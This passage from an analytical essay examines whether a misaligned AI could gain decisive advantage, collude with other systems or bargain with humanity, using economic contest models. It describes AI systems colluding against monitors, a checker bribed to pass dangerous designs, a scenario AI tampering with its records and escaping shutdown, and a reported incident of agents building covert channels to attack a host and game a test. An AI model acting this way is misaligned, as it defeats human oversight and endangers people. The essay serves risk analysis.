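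He argued that during the industrial era, a great power with a 30-year technological lead over the rest of the world could have conquered it. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should have the same effect. He considered leads of that length fairly common in technology. A leading project wouldn't need to out-innovate the world to keep its lead, because it could use everyone's published ideas as well as its own secret ones. Leaks might not help its rivals in time. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build its first bomb.

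Kokotajlo later withdrew the central step of his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if every project keeps its ideas to itself, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. In reality, a leader might make only 10% of its discoveries in-house and take the rest from public research. Kokotajlo compares public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between them then grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

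The leader's advantage is 2^(L/D), where L is the follower's lag and D is the doubling time. Speeding up progress tenfold divides D by ten, so if L stays the same, the advantage becomes enormous. But if the follower can also cover the missing ground ten times faster, L falls by the same factor and the advantage doesn't change. According to Kokotajlo, holding a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the 20th century.

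He did not give up the conclusion entirely. He thought a project that carried out 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably still gain a decisive advantage. He also noted that small groups often gain control of large ones. He usually imagined a company that AI had already taken over. Such a company would not have to fight the United States if it could take over the government through better lobbying and activism and some foul play. We would then learn little from comparing the company's resources with the world's, because the company would acquire its opponent's resources instead of having to defeat them.

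The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose picture of slow takeoff was Kokotajlo's starting point, objected for a different reason. He argued that projects buy access to each other's private innovations all the time, so one that refused to trade would fall behind those that did. He agreed that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo answered that a leader could live on money from investors or a government for several years without selling its best ideas. Another participant found that implausible in an economy growing so fast that rich investors would soon be poor by comparison, and Kokotajlo partly agreed.

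### Attacking before the defence is ready

A leader might not need an overwhelming ratio if it can strike before its rivals have prepared. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of this, which they call the Lag-Attack-Defense model. An AI that reaches dangerous capability first starts to plan an attack. A second AI reaches the same stage after a certain lag and starts to plan a defence. The attack succeeds, and the world becomes unipolar, if

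attack time < lag + defence time.

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes three and the defender lags by 15 days, the defender is ready on day 18 and survives. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate that with modest uncertainty about each number, the attacker would have a 0.3% chance of success. With a lag of 60 days and an attack that takes six, the attacker is almost certain to win, however quickly the defender can prepare.

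They also show how to get a result without exact numbers by assigning a probability to each possible ordering of the three times. In their example, someone who expects lags of months but attacks and defences that take days gets at least a 92% chance of a unipolar outcome. The probabilities are illustrative, and nearly all of the 92% comes from the assumption that the lag is long.

The lag in the inequality helps the attacker only when the hostile AI appears first, since the defender then has to make up for its late start as well as prepare. If the hostile AI appears second, its attack succeeds only when attack time plus lag is shorter than defence time. In the example world, the developers' systems could have been running for months before the misaligned AI was ready to act, in which case the lag would help the developers.

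More rivals also make a complete victory less likely, because the attacker has to beat all of them while dividing its resources between the attacks. If it had an independent 90% chance against each of ten rivals, it would have only a 35% chance of beating all ten. An AI that isn't sure whether it is in the lead has another reason to hold back, because a more advanced rival might destroy it while it is preparing an attack instead of a defence.

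The simple model leaves out how strong the two sides are. An attack permanently disables anyone who has no defence, a completed defence stops every later attack, and resources affect only how long each side needs. For the same reason, the model can't capture Bostrom's point about accelerating growth, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge. They modelled conflict between AI systems on hacking, but think disempowering humanity would be more like a conventional war, which the model doesn't describe well. The model is most useful for the opening days of a conflict between AI systems, and much less useful for working out whether the winner could then defeat governments and armies.

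The model also gives every AI the same attack and defence times, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that making a system serve human values may slow it down. A loyal defender might then need longer than a hostile attacker to do comparable work.

### Growing larger than everyone else

A leader could also become dominant without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what would happen if AI could replace both mental and physical work. Output could then pay for more labour, which would produce more output. If growth becomes hyperbolic, a country that starts out larger reaches each level of output sooner, and its share of the world economy keeps rising and could pass 99%.

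If other countries trade among themselves, a country or an alliance needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States produces about 25%, so the rest of the world would form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson thinks AI could raise the US share above half, because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He estimates that an equivalent rise would bring the United States to about 70%. (The present ratio of US output to the rest of the world's is 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3, or 73% of the total.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

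The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that everyone else can copy technology the leader had to discover. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that performance rose with more computing power. Davidson says the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Physical products are even harder to protect because buyers can take them apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI might earn the most by directing production in places such as Germany. Others would then own the new machines.

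A government could block such trade, but it would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson expects this only from a tightly coordinated leader, such as an alliance determined to outgrow authoritarian states or a small group that has seized power. A misaligned AI would be much like that small group. One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the LessWrong copy of the essay, also expects leaks to become rare once AI does the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and no human spies could join the project. On that view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or possibly months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo.

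Overtaking the rest of the world would be much harder for one company. Davidson imagines a company that briefly has a monopoly on advanced AI and acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the world within nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. He first estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double once AI could do all human work. He later added that by the time the company started building, its AI might be better than that, which made the scenario more plausible to him.

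This kind of lead would be temporary if technology eventually reached its limits, because the followers would reach the same limits later. Davidson answers that the leader could first claim resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that occupied the solar system while it was ahead could make its lead permanent. He is unsure whether a country with 60% of the world economy could take much more than 60% of those resources.

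*Decisive Economic Advantage*, written by the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) for the research organization RAND, studies similar feedback in a model of two competing economies. The model tracks the gaps between leader and follower in technology, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. In some of the thousands of simulated cases, the follower catches up because technology spreads or because capital takes time to adjust. In others, the feedback passes a threshold and a modest lead becomes extreme dominance.

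Sytsma finds that AI that speeds up AI research is enough to produce this dominance but isn't necessary. A leader can also pull away because wide use of its AI generates data that improve the next version, or because its profits pay for more hardware. So small leads might still grow even if automated research speeds up progress only a little. The follower has a much better chance of stopping this slower divergence, particularly if it acts early. Interventions have little effect once self-improving AI is driving the gap.

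Sytsma's simulations show that both results are possible under a wide range of assumptions, but can't show which assumptions are true. They also leave out misaligned AI. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop a leader from pulling away, which deterrence strategists expect them to do.

### Why rivals might not wait

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have a reason to sabotage a rival's AI project whether it goes well or badly, and that the threat of sabotage deters such projects. If the rival lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dictate terms to everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

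Sabotage would start with spies finding out what a project was doing. Insiders or hackers could then corrupt its training data or damage the model so that it performed poorly without anyone knowing why. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which would help to conceal the sabotage. If that failed, a state could attack a data centre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, use missiles. A large data centre could be built deep underground to protect it, but this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction.

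The proposal therefore contradicts Kokotajlo's assumption that the leader can stay ahead for a year or two, because one frightened rival is enough to stop the leader. As precedents for such thinking, Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

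The United States considered preventive attacks on the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programs but carried out neither, and both countries became nuclear powers. Governments may therefore consider a preventive attack but hesitate until it is too late. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, compares the military advantage of superintelligence to that of nuclear weapons. America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years without leading to a unipolar world, although the United States had few bombs at first and didn't try to rule with them. An AI with the same advantage might show less restraint.

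*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes how rivals might fail to act against a state that is close to a decisive advantage. They discover its project but underestimate the threat, accept token concessions and agree to wait. The state uses the extra months to finish the project in secret. The essay's precedent is the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, where the first foreign inspections came two years after a defector's revelations.

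Under accelerating growth, rivals would have far less time than that. In the hyperbolic example with a one-month lag, the leader has only twice the follower's resources a month before T, which rivals could easily mistake for ordinary commercial success. Nearly all of the dangerous widening of the gap comes in the last few days. Rivals would therefore have to act before the evidence of dominance was clear, and they might attack projects that posed no threat. If growth stayed exponential with a doubling time of months, they would have much longer to inspect, negotiate and prepare.

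Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce the risk of mistakes by agreeing in advance on the steps of escalation and letting each other inspect large data centres. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend nearly the opposite for AI systems, which they think should be kept unsure of each other's capabilities so that none is confident enough to attack. The recommendations differ because they rest on different assumptions about bargaining. States that can make and enforce agreements benefit from knowing each other's strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AI systems can't trust each other to keep a bargain, in which case the most capable system would mainly learn that it can win.

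The leader can use sabotage too. Davidson lists cyberattacks on rivals as one way a company might protect a temporary monopoly, and a more capable AI would presumably be better at them. Deterrence is stable only while the followers can still damage the leader's project and the leader can't disable theirs first.

Deterrence also depends on having a target. A state project on the frontier needs enormous data centres, which satellites can see and missiles can reach. The misaligned AI in the example world has 1% of the world's compute, and if it had spread across rented servers in many countries, its computing would look like that of thousands of paying customers. Rivals could threaten the government that had lost control of the AI, but they could not deter the AI itself by threatening to destroy a data centre it no longer needed.

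## The case that AI systems prevail together

Barak and his critics both count the developers' systems in the example world as part of the defence. Karnofsky objects that an AI won't necessarily side with its owner. Humans could lose without any single AI becoming dominant if the systems they relied on joined the attacker, or if a group of systems bargained its way to control of most of the future. They could also lose without a fight if AI took over the work and decisions that now give people influence.

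### An alliance without humans

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals, sharing a world with humanity, would cooperate with each other but not with humans. They could do this without liking each other, as long as they kept their promises. Two parties that would both gain from a deal often refuse it because each expects the other to cheat. People get around this with courts, contracts and reputations, but Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently advanced systems could instead tell whether a promise was sincere by reasoning about each other's code. Humans can't reliably reason about a superintelligence's code, so they couldn't take part in such a deal.

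Yudkowsky gives the example of two AI systems that a developer has set against each other. One designs molecular machinery and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. The other checks the designs for danger and secretly wants to fill the universe with paperclips. The designer could commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. For readers who find such commitments too exotic, he adds that the designer could hide the code for a new superintelligence in its design. It could write the code so that a superhuman checker could see that the new system would divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

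Whether the checker accepts should depend on what people offer it for exposing the plot. Suppose the plot has a probability q of succeeding and would give the checker a share s of the universe, while failure would give it nothing. If people pay a certain reward r for reporting the plot, the checker does better by reporting when

r > qs.

If plotting AI systems offered a checker half the universe and had a 20% chance of success, people would have to promise it a tenth of the universe to match the offer. If 20 plotters were sharing the universe equally, 1% would be enough. A checker that valued each extra galaxy less than the last would accept less. But the checker also has to believe that people will keep their promise, and it might expect to be retrained if it reveals its real goal by asking for paperclips.

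Another version of the argument, which doesn't depend on reading code, is that powerful parties negotiate with each other more often, and with better understanding, than they do with the weak. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, European governments that deeply distrusted each other agreed on rules for dividing up Africa, with no Africans taking part. A ruler who tried to play two empires off against each other could offer each only a local gain, while the empires had trade and borders to settle with each other all over the world. AI systems could exchange thousands of offers in the time a human takes to read one.

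Rivalry between strong powers does sometimes protect a weaker one. Siam stayed independent between British Burma and French Indochina, although it gave up territory to both empires. Misaligned systems with unrelated goals have no more in common with each other than with us. If some of the 20 systems were at least partly loyal, the world might split into two coalitions, with humans in one of them. Yudkowsky's prediction is most convincing when none of the systems is loyal and humans have nothing useful to contribute.

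### Systems that share a flaw

If each of the two developers' systems in the example world had an independent 20% chance of being misaligned, the chance that both were misaligned would be only 4%. If one flaw in a common training method caused the problem, the figure could be as high as 20%. With five independent systems, the chance that all are misaligned falls to about 0.03%, but with a common cause it stays at 20%. AI companies hire each other's staff, train on much the same text and copy each other's methods, so their systems' failures are unlikely to be independent. Buying help from several companies may therefore protect the defenders much less than it appears to.

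Systems can share a flaw without sharing a goal. The same training mistake could lead two systems to each seek as much hardware as possible for themselves, which would make them rivals. If both instead wanted the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, they would have no gains to divide and no reason to cheat each other. The danger of an alliance is therefore greatest among copies whose goals don't depend on which copy achieves them.

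### How fragile is collusion?

Eric Drexler thinks people too readily assume that AI systems would collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he restates an argument from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could get trustworthy answers from several superintelligent systems without trusting any of them. Some systems would compete to propose plans and others to find faults, and a plot would fail if even one critic exposed it. Humans would choose a plan with the systems' advice. More specialized systems would then carry it out in small steps while others monitored them.

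Drexler lists the conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | few | many |
| Effect of a defector | the plot can survive | the plot fails |
| Similarity | shared histories and goals | different histories, opposed goals |
| Communication | free | only through limited channels |
| Decisions | repeated, with visible actions | made once, hard to observe |
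| Knowledge of the situation | shared by all | not shared |

Adding more systems makes a plot harder to keep secret, but much less so if the systems are similar. If 20 different systems each have an independent 95% chance of keeping the secret, the plot stays secret only 36% of the time. If the 20 are copies that always decide alike, it stays secret 95% of the time. The cheapest way for a developer to set up proposers and critics is to run many copies of its best model, but doing so would lose most of the protection that Drexler has in mind.

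Drexler's argument shows that people could build a group of AI systems that resists collusion, but not that they will. It also concerns systems that mainly answer questions, whose operators decide what each one knows and which others it can contact. Rival companies' agents working on the open internet can communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly, so they meet several of the conditions for easy collusion. Even if developers can keep fairly weak systems from colluding, those systems must also achieve something that still protects people when stronger ones arrive. Drexler would use them to plan and build defences in advance.

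Researchers have not yet established how much each condition matters. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on interactions between AI systems, is still asking for general results on how the number of agents, their similarity and the ways they communicate affect collusion.

The most striking recent evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days at OpenAI, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They misused a package repository, a store of ready-made software, as a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.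 The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

The agents built a communication channel that nobody had given them, which counts against any defence that relies on limiting communication. The attack also continued for days without some 500 of the agents, so it didn't need all of them to cooperate. But most of the agents were instances of one model, and OpenAI had been training for teamwork and persistence that spring. The incident is therefore good evidence that copies of a model can coordinate against their developer's wishes, but weak evidence that systems from different companies would do so. The agents were also pursuing a better test score, which is very different from trying to rule the world.

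Redwood Research, where Greenblatt is chief scientist, argues that such coordination could contribute to a takeover even if the agents think only about their current task. They might damage a company's security or leave a hidden foothold that a more ambitious system could use later. Harmful ideas could also pass from one generation of models to the next, so the members of an alliance would not need to exist at the same time.

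### Bargaining instead of fighting

An AI coalition that expected to lose a war might still gain a great deal by threatening one. The standard way to analyse such threats is the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Suppose that AI systems and humans dispute a resource worth 1 in total. The AI side would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost each side c. The AI side can then expect p − c from war, and humans can expect 1 − p − c. Both prefer a deal that gives the AI side a share x if

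p − c < x < p + c.

Suppose the AI side would win a war with probability 0.9, and each side would lose 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting. The AI side would then accept any share from 0.8 up. Humans would expect to get nothing from fighting, so they would concede up to 1.0. Any deal in that range divides the 0.2 that war would waste. If each side had an even chance of winning, the AI side's share would fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The model therefore supports expecting peace, but not on terms that are good for humans, because the terms follow the balance of power.

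Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a slightly different version in which war destroys a fraction d of the resource. The AI side then expects p(1 − d) from war and humans expect (1 − p)(1 − d). If p is 0.9 and d is 0.2, the AI side accepts 0.72 or more and humans concede up to 0.92, so the range is again 0.2 wide. Goldstein applies the model only to AI systems whose power is roughly comparable to ours, because a far more powerful AI would have no reason to negotiate. For comparable systems, he argues that several common causes of war would be unusually strong between humans and AI.

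Humans and AI systems might fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win. Suppose each side would lose 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting. If humans put the AI side's chance of winning at 0.5 and the AI side puts it at 0.9, humans will concede at most 0.6 and the AI side will demand at least 0.8. No deal is possible when the AI side's estimate exceeds the humans' by more than 0.2, the combined loss from fighting. Goldstein thinks such gaps are likely because nobody has fought a war like this before and a score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of victory. Humans might also refuse to see AI systems as opponents they can bargain with, and so assume that humans are certain to win. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff.

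A second difficulty would remain even if both sides knew the odds. Suppose there are two years, each with a resource worth 1, and whoever wins a war in the first year takes both. The AI side would win with probability 0.3 this year but 0.9 next year, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If they keep the peace, the AI side will insist on at least 0.8 next year, so humans would get at most 1.2 in total, even if they received everything this year. They therefore do better by attacking now. Both sides would be better off than in a war if the AI side took only 0.6 next year, but nothing would hold it to a promise to do so once it was stronger.

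Goldstein expects such shifts because AI improves with more computing power and data, sometimes abruptly, and may come to improve itself. He cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rivals can often bargain through a gradual shift, so abrupt ones are more dangerous. Some compromises would themselves shift the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and humans would be weaker if they let the AI improve itself.

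Limiting a war that had already started would also be difficult. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side gains from restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too. Human enemies have often reached that confidence through boundaries that both recognize, such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Many of these boundaries have no equivalent for AI. An AI may have no civilians for us to spare in return for sparing ours, biological weapons don't threaten it, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

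Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry, for example by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica or a say in democratic institutions. He also wants to measure capabilities better and limit how fast they grow. Like Drexler, he favours a wide variety of AI designs, which might have trouble acting together. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate.

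A stronger party might also hold back for its own benefit. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses a simple economic model to argue that, under surprisingly weak conditions, an AI that only wants to acquire things would stop short of taking everything. It draws on three ideas about how people have lived with powerful rulers and bandits. Rulers who compete for subjects have to treat them better, and a ruler who takes a share of all production loses income by ruining the producers. Producers who trade on credit can make goods only after being paid for them, which leaves little for raiders to steal. These are reasons for an AI to keep people productive, but a farmer has the same reasons to look after livestock. The reasons also become weaker if the AI can replace what people produce.

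### A scenario that ends in a settlement

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a scenario that combines an alliance with a bargain. It explores what might happen and is not evidence that any of it will. The story is set mainly in 2027, when three American companies are within about a month of each other and China is more than six months behind.

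The most capable American system, Agent-4, is misaligned and expects its developer to find out. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy and hides the theft. China's leading system, later named Deep-2, is also misaligned and secretly allies with Agent-4. The US president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a rival company's loyal system, to test each other for misalignment. Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, so the results are unclear, but the president has it shut down anyway. By then, copies have escaped abroad. Agent-4 publishes its code and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen begin to use it. It gains influence over their weapons while Deep-2 does the same in China.

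Deep-2 and Agent-4 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and they expect that chance to fall because the United States has more compute to improve Elara-3. They hope for a world war that would cripple human defences. An Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre nearly starts one, but the United States limits its retaliation. The two systems then offer Elara-3 a deal. People would keep the earth, and space would be divided, with half going to Deep-2, a quarter to Agent-4, and a quarter to Elara-3 on behalf of the United States and its allies.

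These terms are strange under the bargaining model, in which a side with a 10% chance of winning can get 75% of what is at stake only if its opponent considers war itself as bad as losing at least 65% of it. The AI Futures Project explains the terms by Elara-3's horror at the deaths a war would cause and its aversion to risk. A person might also value the earth and a quarter of space almost as highly as the earth and all of space. The misaligned systems care little about the earth and are much more willing to gamble. A weaker coalition can therefore get most of the resources from a stronger one if it has less to lose and can do enough damage.

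The scenario also addresses Goldstein's problem of broken promises. Agent-4 and Deep-2 can trust each other at first because neither can seize power alone. That isn't enough for the later settlement, so the three systems design another AI, Consensus-1, to run on most of the world's AI chips and enforce the settlement. Until enough new chips exist, governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and submit to intrusive inspections. Most of these governments believe they have signed an arms control treaty and don't know about the division of space. The Russian and Chinese governments are among those that misjudge their AI advisers, and the misaligned systems eventually abandon the authoritarian regimes that helped them.

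The author admits that the deal could just as plausibly collapse into world war, and says he chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to model. He is also more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. Kokotajlo, who helped shape the story, finds its sudden upheaval and grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, but says similar things happen quite often in the group's role-playing exercises. Those exercises are a much weaker test than experience, because they show what informed players find believable.

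### Losing influence without an attack

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how humans could lose even if nobody plots against them. Companies automate both management and production because those that do grow faster. They increasingly trade with each other in ways that people can't follow. Any company that slows down to consider human welfare loses business to one that doesn't. The automated economy eventually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch argues that removing any one system would change little, because a competitor would take its place.

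Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because these institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill most of those roles, an institution can neglect people without weakening itself. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder for people to resist losing it in the others. A government that got most of its revenue from automated companies, for instance, would have less reason to listen to voters who wanted to restrain those companies.

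A small difference in growth is enough to produce this result if it lasts. Suppose that human-led firms grow by 5% a year and AI-led firms by 10%. If the two groups start equal, human-led firms will make up about 9% of the total after 50 years, even if nobody takes anything from them. A country could require human leadership by law, but its economy might then fall behind. Japan had restricted foreign contact for over two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853 and pressed it to open its ports. It soon began to adopt the technology that had made the Americans stronger.

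People can keep some influence after their labour loses its value if they still own the machines. Retired people consume a great deal without working, and their votes and property rights protect them. AI systems that could grow rich by honest trade would have little reason to overthrow the laws that protected their own property. But retired people live in countries that still depend on workers, many of whom are their children or expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows whether property rights would be as secure if almost none of the owners were needed for production or defence.

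Another reply is that firms made up of selfish AI agents might still serve people well if they had to compete for human customers, much as Adam Smith observed that we get our bread from the baker's self-interest, not his kindness. This requires that people keep enough money to be worth serving and that the agents really compete. If most of the agents are copies of a few models with shared goals, they may only appear to compete.

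The most direct answer to Critch is that loyal AI systems would warn their owners that automation was weakening humanity, and the owners would not knowingly choose to become powerless. This is a good reply where owners can act on the warning. But a chief executive who receives it also learns that a rival will automate if she doesn't. In the example world, the developers' systems could stay loyal and defeat every attack by the misaligned AI, yet still leave people with little influence, because each system would be doing what its owner had asked. To prevent this, the owners would have to agree on limits and check that everyone kept to them, and loyal AI could help with both.

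## How a resource ratio turns into a chance of winning

If the developers' systems stay loyal and have to fight, they will have a 60 to 1 advantage in resources over the misaligned AI. The simplest contest success function, a formula that converts each side's resources into its chance of winning, gives the misaligned AI one chance in 61. Economists have other formulas that give very different chances for the same resources.

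### The ratio form

The most common family of formulas comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study people competing for political favours. If one side commits resources x and the other commits y, the first side wins with probability

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m).

The exponent m sets how strongly resources affect the result. A side with a 10-to-1 advantage wins 76% of the time if m is 0.5, 91% if m is 1 and 99% if m is 2. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe contests with a low m as noisy. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which resources make no difference. As m grows without limit, the larger side becomes certain to win, as in Lanchester's equations of combat.

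The table shows the misaligned AI's chance of winning in the example world.

| Resources against the misaligned AI | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 60 to 1 | 11% | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| 1.5 to 1 (it has captured the commercial compute) | 45% | 40% | 31% |

A high m protects the defenders well, but only while they keep their lead. Capturing the commercial compute raises the attacker's chance more than a thousandfold if m is 2, but only about fourfold if m is 0.5. With the lower m, however, the attacker starts with a chance of one in nine, which is far too high to be safe.

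*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) allows p to be either a side's probability of winning the whole prize or the share of the prize it gets. A 9% chance of ruling the world is very different from a guaranteed 9% of it. If p is a share, the misaligned AI is not a dominant actor in any of the table's entries.

### The difference form

Hirshleifer proposed a second family, in which the chance of winning depends on how many more units one side has than the other:

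p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − y))).

Here k has the same role as m. If k is 0.1, a side with 10 units beats a side with 1 unit 71% of the time, while a side with 100 units beats a side with 10 units over 99.9% of the time. The ratio form would give the larger side the same chance in both cases, because the ratio is 10 to 1 in each.

The two forms therefore disagree about what happens as everyone grows. Suppose we count one unit as 1% of today's compute and set k at 0.02. The misaligned AI then has a 12% chance against the other 99%. If every actor acquires ten times as much compute, the shares stay the same, but the difference form cuts the attacker's chance to about three in a billion. In the ratio form, nothing changes. (The value of k means nothing until we choose a unit, whereas m doesn't depend on the unit.)

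The forms also give different results when one side surrenders. In the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits anything at all. Hirshleifer thought this unrealistic because even an unopposed victor must use resources to locate and take all the spoils. In one of his examples of the difference form, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values the prize more does best by committing about 66 units. The other does best by committing none, and still keeps about 7% of the prize.

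Peace is impossible in the ratio form for a similar reason. If neither side has armed, the first to commit even a tiny amount of resources raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so one side always will. In the difference form, committing a tiny amount barely changes the chance of winning, so both sides may prefer to stay unarmed.

### Which conflicts suit each form

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit battles under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that stay effective. He preferred the difference form where the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. The economist Christian Ewerhart adds another reason to prefer the difference form, based on accounts of military practice. Reinforcements seem to become more and more valuable until a side matches its enemy's numbers, and less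 valuable after that. The difference form also has its turning point where the sides are equal. In the ratio form, the turning point, if there is one, comes earlier. At m = 2, it comes when the weaker side has 58% of its opponent's resources.

*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes the ratio form as well suited to market competition and cybersecurity spending, where results are often partial and change smoothly with investment. However, *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses the ratio form for combat too, so the line between military and other uses is not firm.

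The choice also depends on how luck works. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, associate Hirshleifer's form with additive noise, while most models of conflict assume multiplicative noise. A storm that sinks half of any fleet, large or small, is multiplicative bad luck. One that sinks ten ships whatever the size of the fleet is additive, and a large enough fleet can ignore it.

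A conflict with a misaligned AI might involve both kinds of contest. Its attempts to earn money and break into servers resemble the contests that suit the ratio form. But if it could retreat to hardware that no defender monitors, it would have the kind of refuge Hirshleifer had in mind. Both formulas also leave out the possibility that nobody wins. Jia and colleagues describe versions that add a constant to the denominator to allow for a draw. With 1 unit for the attacker, 99 for everyone else and a constant of 100, the attacker wins 0.5% of the time, the others win 49.5% of the time, and the remaining half of contests are draws.

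### How much skill is worth

So far, a unit of compute has been equally useful to both sides. To allow for skill, let q be the number of units of the defenders' resources that one unit of the attacker's is worth. The attacker's chance in the ratio form becomes

p = (qx)^m / ((qx)^m + y^m).

With 1% of the resources against 99%, the misaligned AI needs a q of 99 for an even chance of winning, whatever the value of m. It needs a q of 60 against the two developers' systems alone, and 1.5 after capturing the commercial compute.

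A cautious attacker would want better than even odds. For a 95% chance of beating all the rest, q has to be about 430 if m is 2, about 1,900 if m is 1, and about 36,000 if m is 0.5. So even an extremely skilful attacker runs a serious risk of losing a noisy contest.

Someone who calls an AI "a hundred times as effective" could mean that its skill is equivalent to having a hundred times the resources, or that it has 100-to-1 odds against an equally large opponent. These claims are equivalent only when m is 1. Jia and colleagues use the second meaning, because their weight for effectiveness multiplies x^m instead of x. Under their formula, an attacker with 1% of the resources needs a weight of about 10 for an even chance if m is 0.5, but 9,801 if m is 2.

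Barak's inequality is the extreme case in which m is infinite and q is the offence-defence ratio. The defenders are then certain to win if their resource ratio exceeds q and certain to lose otherwise. With a finite m, their chance of winning rises gradually as their resource ratio increases past q.

The three positions make different assumptions about these variables. Barak's position requires q to stay well below the defenders' resource ratio, and m to be high enough that a weak attacker rarely wins by luck. His claim that AI can't give attackers an infinite advantage implies that q has a ceiling. He and Edelman argued earlier that intelligence gives little advantage in very long plans, which is a reason to expect a low ceiling. People who follow Yudkowsky expect q to keep rising with the gap in capability until no realistic resource ratio can make up for it. If q reached 10,000, a high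 m would help the attacker, which would win more than 99.9% of the time at m = 2. Karnofsky's objection is about x and y, because an AI side that included the developers' systems would be more likely to win even without any advantage in skill.

Whether q has a ceiling matters more than the exact value of m. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that q is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 990, ten times what the attacker needs for an even fight. The attacker's overall chance of beating everyone is then about 10% if m is 1 or 2, and about 16% if m is 0.5. When m is 1 or 2, nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that q is 990. Evidence that q can't be that large would reassure the defenders much more than a better estimate of m.

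### Compute and strength in board games

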